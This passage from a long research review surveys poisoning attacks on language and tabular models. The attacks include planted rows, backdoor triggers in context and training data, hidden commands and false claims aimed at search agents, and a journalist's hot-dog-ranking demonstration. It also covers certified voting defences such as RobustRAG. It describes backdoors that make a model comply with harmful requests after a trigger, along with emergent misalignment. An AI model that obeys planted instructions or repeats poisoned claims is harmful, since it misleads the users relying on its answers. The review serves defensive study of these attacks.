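Alparslan found that planted rows moved TabICL's representation of the target row but left both class averages almost exactly where they were. A planted row is only one of many in the wrong class's average, so it can hardly move that average, which is why the averaging rule would suggest that TabICL is much safer. Among flipped targets, one copy rotated the target's representation by about 39 degrees and five copies by about 59 degrees (converted from his average cosines). Without an attack, about one of the 25 genuine rows nearest to a target had the wrong label, compared with about 21 for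 targets that one copy flipped.

Internally, this looks surprisingly like evasion. The class averages don't move, but the case to be classified crosses to the wrong side, although nobody has changed its features. TabPFN's altered vote looks more like the result of a corrupted dataset. The same planted row can therefore resemble either evasion or poisoning depending on the architecture, which is a reason not to decide how to classify the attack by looking inside one model.

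Alparslan measured these movements without intervening in them, so he can't say that they cause the flips. The averaging rule is also approximate. With one copy, about a quarter of the flipped targets in TabICL were still nearer to the average of their true class.

### Triggers, genuine rows and altered queries

An attacker who copies a target row has to know that row in advance. A backdoor avoids this by teaching the model to respond to a trigger. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in the context of TabPFN and TabICL, which had to classify network traffic as harmless or malicious. They set certain features in a few context rows to ten standard deviations above the mean and labelled those rows harmless. They then gave malicious traffic the same extreme values and counted how often the models classified it as harmless.

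With 10 planted rows in a context of 2,000, the attack succeeded 96% of the time against TabPFN and 99.7% against TabICL on one dataset, and 100% and 99.7% on another. Accuracy on traffic without the trigger stayed close to perfect. As in BadNets, the model learns to associate the trigger with a label, but here it learns this from the context alone rather than from training.

The researchers also ran XGBoost, a widely used tree-based method, and the backdoor never worked on it. But they trained XGBoost on the clean version of the 2,000 rows, so this result doesn't show that trained models are safer. A test of whether training on the same poison has the same effect would have to train XGBoost on the altered rows, as Alparslan did with his models. Nassiri and colleagues cite earlier work by Pleiter and colleagues that reports strong backdoors in XGBoost under those conditions, so training on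 the altered rows would probably have produced a quite different result.

Two weaker attacks show how much an attack's success depends on planting something false in the right place. In the first, the researchers relabelled malicious rows as harmless but added no trigger. When they altered 5% of the context labels, both models still classified about 99% of ordinary traffic correctly. At 20%, TabPFN remained at 99% while TabICL fell to 88%. In the second, the attacker could choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context and favoured those closest to the opposite class. Accuracy did not systematically decline even when such rows made up 20% of the context. The researchers tested only this one way of choosing rows, on two datasets where all three models were already nearly perfect, so a better selection method might still work.

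They also tried evasion, which changes the row to be classified and leaves the context alone. This worked on all three models, including XGBoost, so it doesn't depend on a model learning from its context. To see whether any change of the same size would work as well, they compared the attack with random noise. On the second dataset, the attack fooled TabPFN, TabICL and XGBoost up to 54, 51 and 52 percentage points more often than the noise did. On the first dataset, at the largest size they tried, the noise fooled TabICL almost as often as the attack did.

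### A proof for the simplest model

The experiments leave open whether a model could learn from its context in a way that one false example can't overturn. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) proved that an attacker can make one simple kind of model predict any number by replacing a single example in its context. The model is a transformer with one layer of simplified attention, trained to fit a line to the examples it is given.

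The reason is visible in von Oswald and colleagues' formula for one step of gradient descent, which such a model approximately carries out:

ŷ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

The prediction is a plain sum, so one term can cancel all the others. Suppose the attacker wants the prediction b and replaces one example with (x′, y′). If S is the sum of yᵢ (xᵢ · x) over the untouched examples, the attacker needs

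y′ = (N b/η − S) / (x′ · x).

With four examples, η = 1, S = 6 and x′ · x = 0.5, a prediction of 10 requires a label of (40 − 6)/0.5 = 68. The formula fails only if x′ · x is exactly zero, which has probability zero for random inputs.

A label of 68 would stand out if the others were between 1 and 5. The proof shows that the attacker can keep either the input or the label ordinary, but it doesn't show that the attacker can keep both ordinary. The attacker also has to know the new case, the other examples and the model's learned weights, which is much more than the attacker in *PoisonedRAG* knows.

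Anwar and colleagues trace the weakness to the learning method, which has no step for recognising and discarding outliers. They point out that ordinary least squares has a similar problem. It would have that problem no matter how long before the prediction someone fitted the line.

Larger transformers, built like GPT-2, were also vulnerable. Changing the input half of one example was enough to bring the prediction very close to the number the attacker chose, although an attacker who could change only labels generally had to change several. But an attack designed for the one-layer model did not produce the chosen number in the larger ones, and attacks transferred poorly between the larger models and least squares. The researchers conclude that such transformers probably don't learn by either textbook method. This is evidence that learning from context isn't literally equivalent to those methods,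 but it doesn't show that context acts differently from training in general. Attacks also transferred poorly between large transformers that differed only in the random starting point of their training.

One result favours the evasion view. The transformers became much harder to mislead when the researchers trained them on attacked contexts, and they lost little accuracy when those attacks altered inputs. Training against attacks that altered three examples also helped against attacks that altered seven. Such training is the standard remedy for evasion, and here it helped the model resist changes to the examples from which it learns. A model that learns from context can acquire this resistance because developers first have to train it to learn, whereas a conventional learning algorithm such as least squares has no earlier training.

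### From table rows to text

Unlike with table rows, a language model already knows a great deal about the subject and task of retrieved text. He and colleagues used text, but their attack also differs from a wrong copy because it changes the wording of labelled examples and leaves the labels correct. Replacing up to five words in every example with synonyms cut Llama2-7B's accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews from 88.6% to 18.5%, with five examples in the prompt. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the altered examples must have done more than withhold useful information. The model must often have given the opposite label or something that wasn't a label.

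Giving the examples random labels reduced accuracy only to 82.1%. On a dataset of emotions in Twitter messages, however, random labels cut accuracy from 73.1% to 43.6%. GPT-4 was more resistant to both. On the film reviews, its accuracy fell from 95.1% to 92.5% with random labels and to 81.5% with synonyms that the researchers had chosen using Llama2-7B.

Small changes of wording did more damage than random labels in the experiments by He et al., whereas false labels caused the damage in Alparslan's tables. The attack by He et al. is therefore more like an adversarial example placed inside the training examples than ordinary mislabelling, and it resembles the targeted poisoning of correctly labelled images. They compared it only with clean examples and random labels, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning a model on the same altered sentences would do as much damage.

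They also altered only part of the pool from which the system drew its examples. With 10% of the pool altered, accuracy on the film reviews fell by more than 7 percentage points, and with 20% it fell by 15. If the system draws five examples at random, 41% of prompts contain at least one altered example when 10% of the pool is altered (1 − 0.9⁵), and 67% do when 20% is altered (1 − 0.8⁵). The attacker here depends on chance to get an altered example into the prompt, but would not if a retriever selected examples by similarity.

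Factually correct context can also mislead a model. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) reports that harmless, correct sentences placed before a question can change a language model's answer. An attacker could therefore use correct statements as well as wrong labels like those in Alparslan's study or false passages like those in *PoisonedRAG*, though the correct rows that Nassiri and colleagues selected had no such effect.

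Perhaps the closest parallel between training and context is in their effects on behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions unrelated to code. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin and colleagues (2025) found that a narrow set of bad examples in the prompt had a similarly broad effect, with the weights unchanged.

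This suggests that the two routes can produce the same kind of generalisation, not just the same success rate. One possible explanation, from the Bayesian account of in-context learning, is that both fine-tuning and a prompt full of bad advice could make the hypothesis "this assistant is careless or malicious" more probable. But the result is weak evidence about ordinary knowledge corruption, because those prompts demonstrate how an assistant behaves, which a web page with a false opening time does not.

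### How much poison it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the once-common assumption that an attacker must poison a certain percentage of the training data, and so needs more poisoned documents for a larger model. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean text and trained each combination from three random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

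With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and still wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and again when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In the fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined the attack's success when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

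The doses from the different settings look like this:

| Attack | Planted items | Share of the collection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG*, Natural Questions | 5 texts per question | 0.0002% of texts | False answer to 97% of target questions |
| Wrong copy, Alparslan | 1 row per target | 0.04% to 0.23% of rows | 53% to 65% of predictions flip |
| Backdoor in context, Nassiri and colleagues | 10 rows | 0.5% of rows | 96% to 100% success with the trigger |
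| Backdoor in training, Souly and colleagues | 250 documents | 0.00016% to 0.0035% of text | Gibberish after the trigger at every model size |

The attack on Natural Questions and the one on the largest trained model required poisoning almost the same tiny percentage of the collection. This is a coincidence, because in both settings the required number of items would stay roughly the same as the collection grew, so the percentage would change. The attacks also differ in their effects. Five planted texts affect one question, so 250 would cover 50 questions at that rate, whereas the 250 training documents install one behaviour that anyone who uses the trigger will set off.

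In retrieval, the number of planted texts matters because unrelated texts, however many the operator adds, don't compete with them for the fixed number of places in the context. After retrieval, the planted share of the context matters, as in *PoisonedRAG*'s tests with one to five planted texts among the five retrieved. Anwar and colleagues found the same dependence on share in their transformers, where longer contexts gave some protection against a fixed number of altered examples but hardly any when the attacker altered the same proportion. If a retriever always returns five documents, a fixed number of well-aimed texts makes up a fixed share of what the model reads.

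Alparslan's wrong copy is only one row in 2,400, which seems to break this rule, but it competes mainly with the rows that TabPFN treats as similar to the target. TabPFN gives those rows most weight, so its attention does much of what a retriever does, but inside the model.

Training has no such selection step, because the model processes every document. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which could offset the larger amount of clean text. They also suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because in the fine-tuning experiment the model stayed the same size while the clean data grew a hundredfold.

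Another reason is probably that most clean data do not contradict the backdoor. In the fine-tuning experiment, the researchers expanded the clean data with harmless requests, which contain no evidence about how to answer a harmful request after the trigger. Like pages about bus timetables in the museum's knowledge base, these requests reduce the poisoned share of the material without competing with the poison.

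If this is right, the figure of 250 documents shouldn't be applied to false facts. When a trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, no other documents counteract the poisoned ones, but a great many documents correctly name OpenAI's chief executive. An attacker might need far more than 250 documents to change the name a model learns in training. Retrieval reduces this problem for the attacker, because the planted texts compete only with the correct documents that also reach the top five.

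The effect of model size also differs between the two settings in tests so far. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned training documents needed hardly changed with model size. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* reports that deeper models need more misleading sentences in their context before they change their answer, but Anwar and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from depth in their line-fitting task. All of these models are small by current standards.

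Souly and colleagues also did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished chatbot, because they did not test whether backdoors planted in a model's initial training would survive the later training that turns it into an assistant. When they continued training on only clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

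## Do false claims and hidden instructions work the same way?

The table rows in Alparslan's study contained no instructions. A web page can contain both claims and instructions, and the first and third views differ on which of them causes the harm. If planted pages work because models follow instructions written by strangers, a model that ignores such instructions should be safe from most of these pages. If they work because models draw conclusions from whatever evidence they receive, the same model should still repeat false claims.

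*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) illustrates the difference with two messages from a website that sells airline tickets. One tells an AI agent to ignore competitors, even cheaper ones. The other promises a 90% refund three days after purchase, which may be a lie. Either could lead the agent to buy there. A defence that looks for commands might catch the first message, but the second reads like an honest offer.

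### A command and a claim on the same page

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested false claims and hidden instructions on the same 13 models. The agents searched the web to answer 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular brand. The researchers replaced up to three of the ten search results with their own pages, so the experiment doesn't test whether an attacker could get a page into those results.

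The closest comparison used text hidden in parts of a page's code that visitors don't see. The text was either a command to the agent or a false statement in favour of the brand, and the rest of the page stayed the same. The commands succeeded in 2 of 572 tests and the false statements in 14, of which 8 involved a single model, Gemini 3 Flash. The false statements did slightly better, but the models may have largely ignored hidden text of either kind.

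False claims did far better in plain view. The researchers tried one page that seemed to come from an institution ("forged authority") and three pages of different kinds that favoured the brand without citing one another ("fake consensus"). They also tried a "citation chain", in which a review cited the institution's page and a forum post cited both. These are some of the success rates:

| Model | Hidden command | Hidden claim | Forged authority | Fake consensus | Citation chain |
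|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0% | 2.3% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 4.5% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.3% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Average of all 13 | 0.3% | 2.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

Eleven of the 13 models resisted every hidden command. With the citation chain, the same eleven recommended the planted brand in 0% to 61% of the tests, depending on the model. A model's resistance to hidden commands therefore does not reliably predict its resistance to false claims. Xu and colleagues also warn that detecting injected instructions does not by itself prevent attacks on the knowledge base.

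But the commands were hidden on one page, while the most successful claims were visible and spread over three. No attack displayed a command openly on several pages, which might have worked better than hiding it on one. The results also don't show how developers trained each model, so they can't show how training against commands affects the way a model handles claims. Commands seem to have become much less effective since *PoisonedRAG*, in which planted instructions usually succeeded, but the two set-ups are too different to compare directly.

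### When a document overrides memory

A false claim often contradicts something the model learned in training, and researchers have disagreed about which one the model follows. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) contrasts two earlier results. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages and found that models still gave the answer they had learned in training about 47% of the time. In 2024, Jian Xie and colleagues wrote fluent passages supporting a false answer, and models gave that answer about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata explains the difference by arguing that a swapped name leaves the passage incoherent. For instance, a passage that credits a film to the wrong director may still describe the right director's career. This explanation is plausible, but the paper's experiments didn't test it directly.

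Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film. The questions were split into three groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. When a single sentence with a false answer preceded the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that answer 99% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 98%. These three models gave the false answer almost as often for well-known subjects as for obscure ones. Llama 4 Maverick was the exception, giving it for 95% of obscure subjects and 72% of well-known ones.

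The results changed when the model first answered from memory and encountered the false sentence only in the next turn of the conversation. This table shows how often each model then switched to the false answer:

| Model | Obscure subjects | Middle group | Well-known subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 88.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 86.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 97.3% | 94.5% |
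| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 78.7% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 52.0% | 43.4% |

Memory therefore gives the model some protection, at least after it has given an answer. An ordinary RAG system is closer to the first test, because the model reads the documents before it answers.

Jeripity Venkata also varied the instructions for 100 of the questions. When told to use only the document, every model gave the false answer every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6% of the time, Claude 8% and Gemini 12%, but Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%. So claims and commands are not entirely separate mechanisms, because a legitimate command can change how much weight a model gives a claim. But an operator who relies on the model's own knowledge gives up the main benefit of retrieval.

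These rates probably overstate how often a document overrides a correct answer the model would otherwise give. Without any document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so there was often no correct answer to override. Jeripity Venkata also scored the answers by looking for names, so a model that mentioned the false name while doubting it may have been counted as following the document.

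Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always repeated a lone false sentence here, although it never recommended a planted brand in the search experiment. In that experiment it had other results to compare and had to recommend a product, whereas here it had only one unsourced sentence and a trivia question. The same model can appear to resist planted text almost completely or hardly at all, depending on what else is in its context and what it has been asked to do.

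Whether a model resists a document that contradicts a fact may depend more on how changeable the fact is than on how well known it is. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), changeability was the better predictor. This is awkward for RAG because people most need documents for facts that change. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring changeability by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, but most facts in that sample were stable.

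A model's memory can also interfere when the model should use only the document. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced a growing share of the names in documents with invented ones and tested how well models reasoned about the contents. Accuracy fell as the share approached half, then partly recovered when all the names were invented. A half-altered document puts familiar names into unfamiliar relationships, which conflict with what the model remembers. A planted page about a real museum also mixes real and invented details, but these tests measured reasoning errors, not whether the models accepted a false claim.

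### What makes a document convincing

Early research on this question used real web pages that disagreed with each other. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) collected 2,208 paragraphs on 238 questions and compared how well they persuaded models such as Llama 2. Later experiments used invented evidence, which gives researchers more control because they can change one feature of a page at a time.

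A simple calculation shows how memory and evidence might combine if a model weighed them perfectly. Suppose its memory favours the true answer to a question by 1,000 to 1. It then reads a page supporting a false answer, and such a page is 50 times more likely to exist if that answer is right. The odds become

1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 to 1

in favour of the truth. A second, independent page brings them to 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4, and the false answer is now more probable. A copy of the first page should change nothing, since it provides no new evidence. For an obscure question on which memory favours neither answer, one page is enough to make the false answer 50 times more probable than the true one.

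Chen and colleagues found that attacks on search agents succeeded more often as the number of distinct sources grew. Repeating the same source or placing it higher in the search results didn't help. The attacker had written all the sources, so they only seemed independent. In Alparslan's study, by contrast, each additional exact copy of a false row made the attack more successful. This difference suggests that language models treat web pages more like testimony, for which the source matters, than like rows in a table.

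But models don't assess claims perfectly either. In Jeripity Venkata's first test, a single unsourced sentence overrode most models' memory of famous facts. Plausibility did have some effect in the *Task Matters* (2025) experiments, where models relied more on what they had learned in training when a passage was less plausible.

A planted claim can also be very short. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied agents that run many searches and write a report with citations. Such agents often consult the same few Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles for many questions on a topic, and anyone can add text to these pages. The researchers altered the search results the agents received, without changing the live web. When they added as few as 13 words promoting an invented name to a search result's summary, between 38% and 51%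 of the reports mentioned that name. In a separate test on 460 questions about food supplements, the reports recommended a made-up compound 10% of the time.

In one example, the added sentence advised diners to choose a restaurant that doesn't exist. The sentence is grammatically a command, but it is addressed to diners rather than to the agent. The agent passed on the recommendation, which isn't obeying the command in any obvious sense.

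Researchers who count mentions can get much higher rates than those who count recommendations. When Chen and colleagues put a claim only in a search result's summary and left the page neutral, agents recommended the brand in 1.2% of the tests. Their agents could also read the neutral page, which may explain part of the difference.

The planted text doesn't even have to be false. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed benchmark questions slightly so that they had different answers, then planted accurate evidence for the changed versions. In the museum's case, this might be a correct page about its holiday hours, which a model then gives as the ordinary hours. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the agents' accuracy on the original questions fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by up to 17.3. A system that blocked every instruction and every false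 statement would still let these pages through.

### A hot-dog champion and the data void

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website about the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a championship that doesn't exist, as he recounts in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google Search were repeating his claims. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, did not repeat them.

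Germain describes a page full of false claims and mentions no instructions to chatbots. The speed also makes it very unlikely that the systems had learned about his talent in training. Some answers noted that the page might be a joke, so he added the claim that it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to give the rest of the page more weight. This is a journalist's demonstration, without a control or a success rate, though he repeated his questions and had other people ask them.

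His question was a data void, a question that few genuine pages address. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that search interest in the topic was flat, which made it easy for one page to dominate. A void makes both of the attacker's tasks easier. The planted page is easily retrieved because it has little competition for the top k places. The model is also unlikely to have learned anything that contradicts the page, since its training data came largely from the same web.

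The void soon fills. A reporter at Business Insider later published a page claiming the title for herself, but a chatbot continued to name Germain as champion. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he said that his own page, some blog posts and his BBC article probably gave him an advantage. The BBC article may have helped support the claim by repeating it, even though it did so to explain that the claim was false.

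A planted instruction should depend less than a false claim on a shortage of correct sources. Greshake and colleagues' planted text made Bing Chat deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, even though the award is well documented. The RAG benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues seems to contradict this, because adding five correct texts per question weakened planted instructions at least as much as it weakened false passages. But the correct texts may have pushed some of the instructions out of the top five results, so that they never reached the model. A better test would fix the number of planted documents in the context and vary only the number of correct ones.

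Google has responded by treating such pages as spam. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that the company's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers, a change Google describes as a clarification of existing rules. This puts the responsibility on the search engine, which selects the text the model receives.

### What training can and can't change

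Suppose the retriever returns a single page, d, which gives the museum's Sunday opening time as 2 p.m. The museum may have changed its hours and published d, or an attacker may have written it. If the text in the context is identical, M(q, {d}) is the same in both cases, apart from any randomness in the model's word choice. Training can change whether the model accepts the page, but it can't make the model accept the page only when it is genuine. To tell the two cases apart, the model needs something that differs between them, such as the page's source, another document or its own memory.

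A model that rejected every page announcing new opening hours would be useless as a guide to them. If 99 in 100 such pages are honest, rejecting them all would cause 99 wrong answers and prevent one. Schlichtkrull makes the same point when he writes that "persuadability is a feature, not a bug". Commands don't present this dilemma, because an operator seldom wants a model to take orders from an unknown web page. A developer can therefore train the model to ignore them all without finding out which ones are honest.

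Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect record in the main search experiment shows that a model can resist false claims when it has other evidence to compare. But in a smaller test of whether agents would install add-on software, Chen and colleagues found that the same model rejected OpenClaw, a genuine agent framework, in 8 of 10 cases without any attack. GPT-5.4-mini had also resisted almost everything in the main experiment, but in this test it and GPT-5.5 together accepted invented add-ons backed by a fake consensus in 17 of 18 cases. These numbers are small, but they suggest that suspicion of false claims can also lead a model to reject true ones, and that resistance in one area may not extend to another.

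A prompt that asks a model to be careful doesn't identify which document is false. *Prevented is Not Protected* tested a prompt that urged caution about unreliable evidence. With one planted passage in the context, the prompt raised the share of answers endorsing the false claim from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. The answering model was Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, so newer models may respond better to such a prompt.

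Giving models more information is a more reliable defence. Schlichtkrull tested 19 models on 60 scenarios in which a research agent had found a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. Without help, the models passed on between 62% and 98% of the misleading documents. The rates for two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, were 80% and 85%. A fact-check reduced GPT-4.1's rate from 90% to 45%, a warning about the source reduced it to 25%, and both together reduced it to 7%. With both, 18 of the 19 models had rates of 10% or less. However, someone has to find evidence for the fact-check, and in a data void the planted page may be the only evidence.

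## Do voting defences carry over from training data to retrieved documents?

Fact-checks and source warnings help only if someone has already investigated the planted page. Voting defences can work even if nobody knows which items are malicious, because they limit how much any single item can influence the result. Researchers call such a defence certified if they can prove that up to a stated number of malicious items cannot change the result. Some of the strongest proofs concern poisoned training data. If planted documents poison a system that learns from its context, similar proofs should be possible for retrieval.

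### One vote for each part of the training data

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into separate parts, train one model on each part, and classify new cases by a vote among the models. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself, so an attacker who inserts an example can't move any others to a different part. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide the sum by the number of parts, and use the remainder to pick the part.

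Suppose the winning label has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂. Inserting or removing one training example changes one part, and therefore at most one model and one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. After r such changes, the lead is still at least n₁ − n₂ − 2r. The prediction stays the same as long as

r ≤ (n₁ − n₂ − e) / 2,

where e is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one. The largest whole number r that satisfies this is the prediction's certificate.

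For example, 50 spam filters, each trained on a separate part of the training mail, vote on a message. 31 vote "honest" and 19 vote "spam", a lead of 12. If ties count as "honest", the certificate is 6, because six poisoned examples can change at most six votes, which would make a 25–25 tie. A seventh could make it 24–26. If ties count as "spam", the certificate is 5. Rewriting an existing example counts as two changes, since the new version may land in a different part.

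The proof holds whatever the poisoned examples contain. With more parts, it allows larger certificates, up to half the number of parts, but each model has less data to learn from. The last column of this table gives the number of insertions or removals at which the system still provably classifies half of the test images correctly.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
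|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 photographs) | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| GTSRB (39,209 traffic signs) | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |

The guarantee is impressive for digits but modest for photographs, where nine examples are only 0.018% of the training data. It may still be hard to improve on. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that Deep Partition Aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's conjecture about the limits of such defences is true and the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

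Voting defences mainly slow prediction. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, trained 16 slimmed-down models on 1.28 million small images in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for a single large model. But the 16 models took 119 seconds to classify 50,000 images in small batches, while the single large model took 15.

Levine and Feizi adapted their method from a defence against evasion. In that defence, each vote is based on a random selection of an image's pixels, with the rest blanked out, so an attacker who can alter only a few pixels can affect only some of the votes. Because voting also protects against hostile inputs, its success on retrieved documents would be weak evidence that the documents are training data.

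### One vote for each retrieved document

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the closest counterpart for retrieval to voting defences for training data. The model answers the question from each retrieved document separately, so a planted document can corrupt only the answer drawn from it. The system then combines the answers.

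For multiple-choice questions, it can simply count votes. Suppose the attacker gets t planted documents into the top k, pushing out the t lowest-ranked genuine ones. If the leading answer among the remaining genuine documents is ahead by more than t votes, the planted documents can't change the result.

The arithmetic is almost the same as before. Suppose eight of ten documents support "10", two support "2 p.m.", and the attacker's documents push out only supporters of "10". Two planted documents leave six genuine votes against two, and two planted votes are too few to overcome that lead of four. Three planted documents leave five genuine votes against two, and the three planted votes make it a tie. Levine and Feizi's formula also gives a limit of two if a tie goes against the right answer.

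Free-text answers are harder to count because "10", "at ten" and "it opens at 10" are different strings for the same answer. RobustRAG's keyword method extracts the informative words from each answer and counts how many answers contain each word. It keeps the words that reach a threshold, then has the model answer using those words instead of the documents.

Under the default settings for short answers, a word passes the threshold if it appears in at least two of the ten answers. A single planted document can't get a new word past the threshold, but it can supply the second appearance of a word that is already in one other answer. To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues list every set of words that an attacker could produce and check that the model answers correctly from each one.

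Their other method combines the documents as the model writes. For each next word or piece of a word, the model computes probabilities from each document separately, and the system adds them up. No probability exceeds 1, so t planted documents can add at most t to the total for any word, which is not enough to overtake a word that leads by more than t.

The researchers used Google Search to retrieve ten documents per question and allowed one planted document. These are the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

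| Task and method | No defence, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice on current affairs, vote | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers on current affairs, keywords | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers on current affairs, decoding | 61% | 61% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, decoding | 57% | 53% | 36% |
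| Biographies (score out of 100), keywords | 72 | 62 | 46 |

For 31% of the Natural Questions sample, no text in the planted document could have made the keyword method answer wrongly. There is no such guarantee for the other questions, but attacks on them could still fail. In tests with one of *PoisonedRAG*'s texts, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 38% without a defence to 9% with the keyword method and 5% with the decoding method. For a planted instruction, it fell from 93% to 10% and 6% respectively. The defence thus works about equally well against claims and instructions, without having to distinguish between them.

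When there was no attack, the defence lowered accuracy on short answers by at most 7 percentage points with the two models in the main tests, but it lowered scores for biographies by up to 15 points out of 100. Answering took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long with the defence.

These certificates are also less useful to an operator than Levine and Feizi's. Xiang and colleagues' procedure requires documents known to be clean and the correct answer to the query. An operator can therefore use it to evaluate a system on a test set, but not to check whether an answer given to a user is safe.

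### Keeping the documents that agree

Reducing documents to keywords discards much of their content, which is probably why the biographies got worse. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to select documents. A smaller model checks every pair of answers for a contradiction. The system then looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, and the language model reads that set together. If several sets are equally large, the system prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.

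ReliabilityRAG preserved much more of the quality of long answers than RobustRAG did. With GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, biographies scored 81 without a defence, 61 with RobustRAG and 80 with ReliabilityRAG. A hostile instruction in the lowest-ranked document reduced the score to 10 without a defence, but biographies still scored 61 with RobustRAG and 79 with ReliabilityRAG.

If the contradiction checker never erred and fewer than half the documents were planted, the selected set would contain all the genuine documents and no planted ones. For an imperfect checker, Shen and colleagues prove only that if at most a fifth of the documents are planted, the probability that a planted document gets into the set shrinks towards zero as the number of documents grows.

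But the theorem also requires the checker's rate of false alarms between genuine answers to be less than 0.5 divided by the number of genuine documents. That limit is about 6% for eight genuine documents and 1.25% for 40. The researchers' checker is right 91% of the time on a standard benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These figures don't measure false alarms directly, but they suggest that the condition is hard to meet.

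*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for agreement among documents in a separate encoder's internal representations. For each document, it measures how adding the document to the question shifts the encoder's representation, then subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic. It then computes the geometric median of the results, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. This point stays near the majority if fewer than half of the documents are planted. The system discards outliers and passes at most half of the documents, rounded up, to the language model.

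They prove that no planted document gets through if fewer than half of the documents are planted, the genuine ones lie close enough together, and the planted ones lie far enough away. An operator can't check the distance conditions without already knowing which documents were planted. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who writes a false document that the encoder places among the genuine ones. The researchers tested attackers who knew the method but couldn't query the encoder, and these attacks succeeded only slightly more often.

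By default, they planted one document among ten. This table shows attack success with the black-box texts from *PoisonedRAG*, with accuracy without an attack in brackets. The answering model is Mistral-7B.

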